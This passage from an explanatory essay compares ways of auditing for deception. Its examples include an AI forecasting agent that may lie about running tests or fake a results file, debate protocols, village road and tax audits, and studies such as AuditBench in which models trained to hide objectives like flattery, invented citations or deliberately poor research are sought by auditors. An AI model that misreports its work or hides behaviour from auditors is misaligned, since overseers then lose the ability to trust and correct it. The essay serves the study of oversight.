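One reviewer who reads everything can notice any contradiction, but may still miss some. In *LH-Deception*'s simulated consulting projects, an auditor with the full history found only about 7 per cent more deception than one that saw single steps.

### The cost of false alarms

All these calculations assume that reviewers never object to honest work. If each of ten independent reviewers wrongly objects to 5 per cent of honest reports, at least one objects to

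1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent

of them. Suppose the retailer has 1,000 reports, 100 of them contain a lie, and each reviewer catches a given lie with probability 0.2. If the retailer investigates every report that draws an objection, it investigates 450, of which only 89 contain a lie.

The retailer could instead investigate only when two reviewers object. This reduces false alarms from 40 per cent of honest reports to 9 per cent, but also reduces the share of lies caught from 89 per cent to 62 per cent. The retailer would then investigate about 140 reports, and fewer than half would contain a lie. Requiring more objections is worthwhile if investigations are expensive and a missed lie does little harm, but not if a single lie could determine whether the retailer signs the lease.

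False alarms also make skimming less attractive. If skimmers wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest entries, skimming the whole log produces about 50 false alarms, and the retailer has no money left to investigate them. It could instead skim 667 entries and spend the rest of the budget carefully reading the 33 or so that the skimmers flag. This catches a single false entry 12 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for skims alone and 9 per cent for careful reads alone, and a careful reader has confirmed every accusation.

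Comparing entries in pairs can produce many more false alarms than reading them one by one. A reviewer who wrongly sees a contradiction in one honest pair out of 10,000 would report about 50 false contradictions in a log with 499,500 pairs. As the log grows, the number of false alarms rises in proportion to the number of pairs.

### Checking one claim to learn the rest

A reviewer who can check only one claim may still learn everything if the sender has a reason to be truthful about the others. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, give the example of a firm hiring a programmer. The firm wants to know the candidate's skill at maths, *x*, and coding, *y*, but can test only one. The candidate wants the firm to believe that *x* + *y* is as high as possible.

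If the firm always tests maths, it learns nothing about coding. If it lets the candidate choose the test, it also learns that the other skill is no higher than the one it tests. It can learn both skills exactly by asking the candidate to report maths as a share of total skill,

*p* = *x* / (*x* + *y*)

and then giving the maths test with probability *p* and the coding test otherwise. A candidate with *x* = 0.6 and *y* = 0.2 should report 0.75. If the firm tests maths and finds 0.6, it infers that coding is 0.2, because 0.6 is three-quarters of 0.8.

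Suppose the candidate reports 0.5 instead, claiming to be equally good at both. Half the time, the firm tests maths, finds 0.6 and infers a total of 1.2. The other half, it tests coding, finds 0.2 and infers a total of 0.4. The average is 0.8, the same as for telling the truth. No other false report does better on average, and a candidate who dislikes risk does worse by lying.

The same idea works with any number of claims. Suppose the agent gets credit for the total savings it finds across many product lines. The retailer checks one line, chosen with probability equal to its share of the claimed total, and gives no credit if that claim is false. The agent has found $90,000, including $10,000 on toys. If it claims $20,000 on toys, the total rises to $100,000, but the retailer checks toys with probability 0.2. The agent's expected credit is then $80,000, which is $10,000 less than it would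 get by reporting honestly. One check is enough because the agent loses its credit for every line if the check exposes a lie.

This method fails when claims are valuable only in combination. Suppose the retailer can check only one claim, and will use a forecast only if the data were clean and the model passed its test. An agent that cleaned the data but skipped the test gets nothing by admitting it. If it claims to have done both, it succeeds whenever the retailer checks the data. To remove any reason to lie, the retailer would always have to check the test. But an agent that ran the test and never cleaned the data would then succeed by lying, so the retailer would always have to check the data too, which it can't do with only one check.

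Carroll and Egorov prove that one check can reveal the full truth if the sender's payoff is additive, as with the savings, or submodular, meaning that each quality adds less when the others are high. If the payoff is strictly supermodular, meaning that each quality adds more when the others are high, no rule for choosing the check can reveal the full truth. Much of the forecasting agent's work is probably closer to the supermodular case, because a good test on bad data is worth very little.

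Their model also assumes that a check reveals the exact truth and that the reviewer knows what the sender stands to gain. The retailer's careful reads are imperfect, so an honest agent loses all its credit if one of them wrongly contradicts its claim. People who worry about scheming also can't assume they know what an AI wants. The method can discourage an AI from lying to earn credit, but losing credit may not deter an AI that lies for some other purpose.

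### Debating one disputed step

Random checks are inefficient when somebody knows where the lie is. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges. If a second AI finds that the forecasting agent reported a test with no matching command in the log, it can direct the retailer to that entry. One careful read of the entry catches the lie with probability 0.9, compared with 0.09 for 100 random reads. The second AI still has to search the log, but its time may cost much less than the retailer's.

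Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from code review. One AI writes a large change to a program, and a second claims that a function in it returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes one step, a call to a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company is running a different version. The judge only has to check which version the company is running and doesn't need to understand the rest of the code.

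This works only if the honest debater can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano (2020, *Debate update*) had people debate physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often construct what they call an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal error that neither side can locate.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a huge number that mathematicians know isn't prime but can't factor. A dishonest debater claims it has no smaller prime factors, picks a number *X*, and argues that there are no factors below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which would be able to find the factors. The honest debater can only say there must be a mistake somewhere.

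A dishonest opponent can make the same complaint about a long and correct argument. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument whose steps nearly always hold up when someone checks them. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA example would defeat debate, since a judge might learn that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. They found no similar clue in the physics arguments. They conclude that people may be able to trust an argument only if random checks would find a flaw when its conclusion is wrong, either because the argument is short enough or because it would take many flaws to make the conclusion wrong.

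Obfuscation is less of a problem for claims about what an agent did. If the forecasting agent says it ran a test, its opponent can look for the command. But if the agent says its forecast will hold next year, the claim may rest on hundreds of small judgments about the data, and neither side may be able to identify which is wrong.

Debaters can also avoid commitment by being ambiguous and later choosing whichever meaning suits them. Barnes and Christiano counter this by saving a copy of the debater with each statement. The opponent can later question the copy, which doesn't know which part of the argument the debate went on to examine. Like questioning accomplices separately, this can expose inconsistent answers, but it doesn't help find a flaw that neither debater knows about.

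In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, an honest debater can win without finding the flaw in a dishonest opponent's argument. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If Alice has hidden an error so well that she can't find it herself, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice with computing effort comparable to hers.

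However, Bob can also defeat some correct arguments. Suppose an argument needs all of its 1,000 steps, and Bob gives each a 99.9 per cent chance of being right. If the chances are independent, the whole argument has only a 37 per cent chance of being right, and Alice may not be able to show that 99.9 per cent is too low for any particular step. To be sure of winning, an honest Alice needs a "stable" argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in these probabilities. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the researchers later found and fixed the error.

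*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) explicitly connects stability to random checks. Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers support it. If she claims that two-thirds support it when no majority does, at least a quarter of the papers she counts don't support it. Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing her by checking one of them at random, and 16 such checks would expose her about 99 per cent of the time. If she claims that 50 out of 99 support it, one false claim could create her majority, so Bob might have to check all 50.

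In their protocol, Bob wins immediately if he can show that Alice's argument is as delicate as the one with 50 papers. Otherwise he picks a claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure, and Alice has to defend it by dividing it further. If he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false claim at each level, each attempt has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim three levels down, and about 290 attempts are enough to reach one with 99 per cent confidence. If each division produces 99 claims, checking every claim at that level would mean checking 970,299. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only for verdicts on individual questions.

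These proofs assume that the judge decides the last small claim correctly. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), several experiments have found judges more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half of the time. But *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that in most such experiments the judge could not see the reference material, and that a liar can win a debate by being more convincing. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) took account of judges' prior beliefs, so that answers they already knew would not be credited to debate. It found that debate helped human judges correct themselves but did not help weaker AI models do so. A retailer that wants to save money by using a small model as the judge should first test the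 model on logs in which the retailer has planted lies.

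## What audits show about coverage and depth

Auditors of real deceptions usually know only what they have found, unlike a retailer that plants lies in its own logs and knows how many there are. To work out what they missed, auditors need another source of evidence. Researchers had one in a few studies, because engineers dug up the roads in question, tax evaders later came forward, or the researchers had trained the deception into a model themselves.

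### Digging up village roads

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a road with a government grant. The average project cost about $8,900, and the villagers in charge had to account for all of it. They could steal by reporting more rock and sand than they had bought, or by billing for work that volunteers had done. Government auditors normally visited about 4 per cent of such projects. Before building began, every village in randomly chosen areas learned that auditors would certainly come and would present their findings at a public meeting.

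Olken measured theft separately from the audits. When the roads were finished, his engineers dug ten holes in each one and measured the layers of sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about pay. Olken used these data to estimate each road's actual cost and subtracted it from what the village said it had spent. Some material always gets lost during construction, so he also built four short test roads to measure the loss. Nobody told the villagers about the engineers in advance, so officials could not prepare for these measurements as they could for the audit.

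In villages with the usual 4 per cent chance of an audit, 27.7 per cent of the reported spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent in villages where an audit was certain. Increasing coverage 25-fold therefore removed only about 30 per cent of the missing money. Estimates of the reduction range from about 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the statistical method, and Olken settles on about eight. The levels depend on how well the test roads captured normal losses, but the difference between the two groups depends on this less.

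Officials lied mainly about things that were hard to check. The prices they reported were almost exactly right, and nearly all the missing money came from exaggerated quantities. Anyone can ask a supplier what sand costs, but finding out how much rock lies under a finished road is much harder.

The auditors reported problems in 90 per cent of the villages they visited, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts or a purchase without written bids. These may be suspicious, but they don't prove theft, and officials knew that prosecutions were rare. Villages with better paperwork scores had less money missing, so the auditors were not useless or entirely corrupt. But their scores for the physical condition of the road did not predict how much was missing.

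Weak penalties probably mattered too. Olken estimates that missing spending fell to about 6 per cent in audited villages whose head faced re-election within two years. A village head with an election coming up has more to lose from an embarrassing public meeting, even if the auditors can't prove anything.

The auditors examined accounts and construction but not who got the jobs, so some officials may also have benefited by hiring relatives. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, when the average household's chance was 30 per cent. Olken considers whether officials hired relatives because they would work better, but he finds some evidence of favouritism. His measure of missing money would not include this favouritism, so it may overstate how much the audits reduced corruption overall.

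Olken separately tested whether more reviewers would help. In some villages, he had hundreds of invitations sent to the meetings where officials explained their spending, and attendance rose by about 40 per cent. The total amount missing fell by only 2 or 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 points, but missing materials hardly changed, and materials made up most of the cost.

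The villagers apparently didn't know more about missing wages than about missing materials. But workers who had gone unpaid could hope to recover their own wages, while a villager who complained about the rock would share any benefit with everyone who used the road. The extra reviewers therefore helped mainly where they had a personal reason to check.

### What random tax audits missed

In Indonesia, much of the money still went missing under full audit coverage because the auditors could seldom prove theft. In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025) examined over 105,000 random audits of individual US tax returns for 2006 to 2013 and found that whole types of evasion escaped the audits almost entirely. Auditors detected unreported income equal to about 4 per cent of true income overall, but only 0.6 per cent among the top 0.01 per cent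 of earners.

Random audits seem to have missed much of the offshore tax evasion by the very rich, which weakens the explanation that they are more honest about their taxes. Guyton and colleagues studied a crackdown on offshore accounts that began in 2008, after which tens of thousands of people disclosed money they had hidden abroad. Random auditors had previously checked whether 98 of these people were reporting their foreign accounts properly, and had flagged fewer than five. This comparison somewhat understates what auditors catch, since anyone they had caught earlier would have had nothing left to disclose. But nearly 7 per cent of the top 0.01 per cent eventually appeared on the lists of likely evaders, far more than the random audits had suggested.

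Private businesses were the other large gap. The profits of partnerships and S corporations, a common type of private company, count as their owners' personal income. Auditors who examined an owner's personal return seldom examined the company's books, and they found about 5 per cent of this income unreported. When the tax authority audited a random sample of 4,515 S corporations directly, for 2003 and 2004, auditors found 19.5 per cent of net business income unreported. The two figures cover different years and mixes of businesses, but examining the companies' books probably accounts for much of the difference.

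Even the company audits may have missed a lot of unreported income. They found that large S corporations with owners in the top 0.1 per cent failed to report only about 5 per cent of their income. Yet these owners were the most likely to take part in a scheme in which a company buys insurance from an offshore firm that its owner also controls. The tax authority considers many of these arrangements abusive.

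More random audits of the same kind would only have narrowed the margin of error around a wrong figure, because evaders could hide income where none of the auditors could detect it. The tax authority tries to correct for missed evasion by comparing auditors with one another. If the most thorough auditors find twice as much as the average auditor on similar returns, it assumes that the average auditor misses half. This correction raises the estimate of unreported income from about 4 to 11 per cent of true income. But it assumes that the best auditors find everything, so it misses offshore accounts that even they can't detect.

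Guyton and colleagues therefore estimated the missing evasion from other sources. For offshore accounts, they took an estimate of Americans' wealth in tax havens in 2007, assumed that 95 per cent of it was hidden, and assumed it earned a taxable 6 per cent a year:

$1,058 billion × 0.95 × 0.06 ≈ $60 billion

The researchers assumed that private business owners failed to report 20 per cent of business profits and smaller shares of investment income. They then divided the hidden income among income groups and repeated the exercise with more cautious and more aggressive assumptions.

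| Assumptions | Hidden offshore income | Share of all unreported income that belongs to the top 1% | Share of the top 1%'s true income that is unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits only | Hardly any | 11% | 2.3% |
| Cautious | $29 billion | 21% | 5.6% |
| Best guess | $60 billion | 33% | 9.2% |
| Aggressive | $165 billion | 44% | 14.9% |

These figures leave out the correction for less thorough auditors. With that correction, the top 1 per cent fail to report 12.4 per cent of their income, or 17.1 per cent once Guyton and colleagues add offshore and business evasion. An earlier version, by Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2021), gave a single estimate that such evasion increased the top 1 per cent's unreported income by 50 per cent.

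According to Guyton and colleagues, the inequality researchers Gerald Auten and David Splinter keep the top 1 per cent's share of unreported income at about 18 per cent over time and argue that audit data support this. Guyton and colleagues reply that those data have the same gap that their own work is trying to fill. After correcting for less thorough auditors, they estimate that the share is between 22 and 39 per cent.

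The lower end of that range is not far from 18 per cent. Much of the range's width comes from uncertainty about who committed the evasion that weaker auditors miss, which can change the estimated rate for the top 0.1 per cent by about ten percentage points. It is also unclear how much of this counts as lying, because Guyton and colleagues include honest mistakes and arrangements that a court might find legal. The evidence that random audits missed a great deal at the top is much stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of the amount.

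### How checking more can encourage better hiding

Guyton and colleagues use a model to explain why the best-hidden evasion is concentrated among the rich. In the model, a taxpayer can pay a fixed price to make evasion harder to detect, and that price matters less to someone with more to hide. Frequent audits also make paying it more attractive if they catch only simple evasion.

Suppose it costs $20,000 to hide income well enough that an ordinary audit never finds it. Suppose also that an audit always catches simple evasion, and that anyone caught pays $1.50 for each dollar of tax evaded. If 4 per cent of taxpayers are audited, simple evasion costs an average of 6 cents per dollar evaded, so hiding income saves money only for someone evading more than about $333,000 in tax. At an audit rate of 17 per cent, roughly the share of the top 0.01 per cent that the tax authority audited each year,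 the threshold falls to about $78,000.

If the authority audits everybody, simple evasion no longer pays. People who would have evaded less than $20,000 become honest, and those who would have evaded more than that pay to hide it. The authority then finds no evasion, though the largest evaders are still evading.

Likewise, if the retailer checked every forecast for a results file, the agents with the most to gain from skipping the test might fake the file. The retailer would then find no missing files and might wrongly conclude that the problem had disappeared.

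Deeper audits can find what shallower ones miss, even if they cover fewer people. The tax authority also runs targeted audits, some by specialists in wealthy taxpayers. For the top 0.01 per cent, targeted auditors recommended an extra $967 million in tax per year. That is at least 1.2 per cent of the tax the whole group owed, even if everyone they didn't audit was honest. The random audits implied less than 0.05 per cent, though sampling variation makes that figure imprecise. The targeted auditors chose people they suspected, so their success reflects better selection as well as greater depth.

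### Looking for a hidden objective

Language models can be easier to audit than taxpayers, because researchers can train a model to hide something and then see whether auditors find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to discover it.

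Three of the teams succeeded. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), their success depended heavily on having samples of the model's training data, and the team without the data failed. The teams could also test the model's behaviour and use interpretability tools, which examine the calculations inside a model. Like the books of an S corporation, the training data were records from the source of the behaviour, and the model couldn't change them. But only one team lacked the data, and it may instead have failed because it was less skilled or less lucky.

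Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced them with AI agents that could start afresh each time. An agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of its attempts and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

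Four independent investigations, each with a 13 per cent chance of success, would find the objective about 43 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), if whoever combined the results always recognised the right answer. Ten would find it 75 per cent of the time. So unless "many" meant about four, pooling did worse than the formula for independent reviewers predicts. The agents may have fixated on the same wrong ideas, or the combining step may have overlooked correct answers. Pooling was still a large improvement and required no new kind of access.

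A second agent, which tested whether a model consistently behaved in a given way, had more trouble with subtle behaviours. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports that these included self-promotion and deliberately doing research badly.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Testing on a single hidden objective can't show which auditing methods work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to hide one of 14 behaviours each, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They combined two ways of teaching each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times with each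 model and set of tools.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three special prompting methods, used by hand | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same methods, with another model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| A tool that adjusts the model's internal calculations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

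The three special methods were making the model continue plain text outside a conversation, writing the opening words of its answer, and having it write the user's next message. They did not improve the average result until another model applied them on a large scale. The investigator often didn't use them properly, and it never tried plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Here, trying more prompts with the same access helped much more than access alone.

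Tools for looking inside the models helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on the models trained more strongly against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues found that useless clues can distract an investigator. For instance, models adjusted to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. More access therefore deepens a review only if the reviewer can use it.

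The right tool can help more than repeating the same audit many times. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific legislation. An investigator using ordinary chat identified this in 1 of 16 runs. At that rate, a 95 per cent chance of at least one success would take about 47 independent runs and leave someone with 470 guesses to check. With a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words, the investigator succeeded in 14 of 16 runs. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case because the tools made such a difference, so it doesn't show how much they typically help.

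In another case, a model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The investigator found this by having the model write users' messages, in which many of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. No tool for looking inside the model helped. For one set of models with this behaviour, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

How the audited models were trained mattered as much as which tools the investigator used. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded 51 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22 per cent on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points. The tools that look best on easy models may therefore be of little use against a model that is good at hiding, and nobody knows which group future models will resemble.

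These success rates are probably too optimistic in some ways. An investigator that makes nine wrong guesses and one right one counts as successful, though a developer would have to check all ten. Narrow training may also leave traces that make the behaviours easier to find than ones that arise naturally. On the other hand, a more capable investigator might use the tools better. The behaviours also differ from the forecasting agent's lie, because a flattering model flatters in ordinary conversation, while a false claim about a skipped test may look exactly like a true one.

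### Catching a lie and preventing it

The studies of roads, taxes and models are hard to compare directly because they varied different things and measured different outcomes.

| Audit | What varied | Could the audited party adapt? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village roads | Coverage, and separately the number of villagers at meetings | Yes, officials knew before building began | Deterrence |
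| US tax returns | Depth, by comparing different kinds of audit | Yes, over many years | Detection |
| One hidden objective, four human teams | Depth, mainly access to training data | Only through earlier training | Detection |
| The same objective, AI investigators | Number of investigations | Only through earlier training | Detection |
| 56 models with hidden behaviours | Depth, and the number of prompts tried | Only through earlier training, at two strengths | Detection |

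Audits can deter people without catching them. In Olken's experiment, his engineers measured the missing money before the final audits. Auditors had visited some villages during construction, but theft fell by about as much in the villages they had not yet visited. The threat of an audit therefore seems to have caused most of the drop, just as it deterred the Danish taxpayers who received letters.

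Audits can also catch a lie without deterring anyone. In the experiments on models, the audited model had no choice about adopting its hidden behaviour, and nothing suggests that it expected an audit or had anything to lose from one. Finding such a behaviour is valuable because the developer can then retrain the model or decide not to release it. But the experiments don't show that the prospect of an audit would make another model more honest.

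None of these studies varied coverage and depth separately for the same subjects while letting those subjects adapt, so they don't show whether a fixed budget is better spent on coverage or depth. They do show that either can be the limiting factor. Depth was the limit when auditing every road left about a fifth of the spending unexplained, and when over 100,000 tax audits missed most offshore accounts. In *AuditBench*, the limit was coverage, because special access helped investigators little until they had a way to try many prompts.

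The retailer could adapt Olken's design to compare coverage with depth. It would tell some agents that it checks 4 per cent of their reports and others that it checks all of them, and would check at those rates. Within each group, it would tell half of the agents that reviewers read only the summary and half that they also read the command log. To measure how many agents lied, it would compare every report with a separate record that it had not mentioned to any of them. As with the holes in the road, this comparison would reveal lies that the announced checks had missed.
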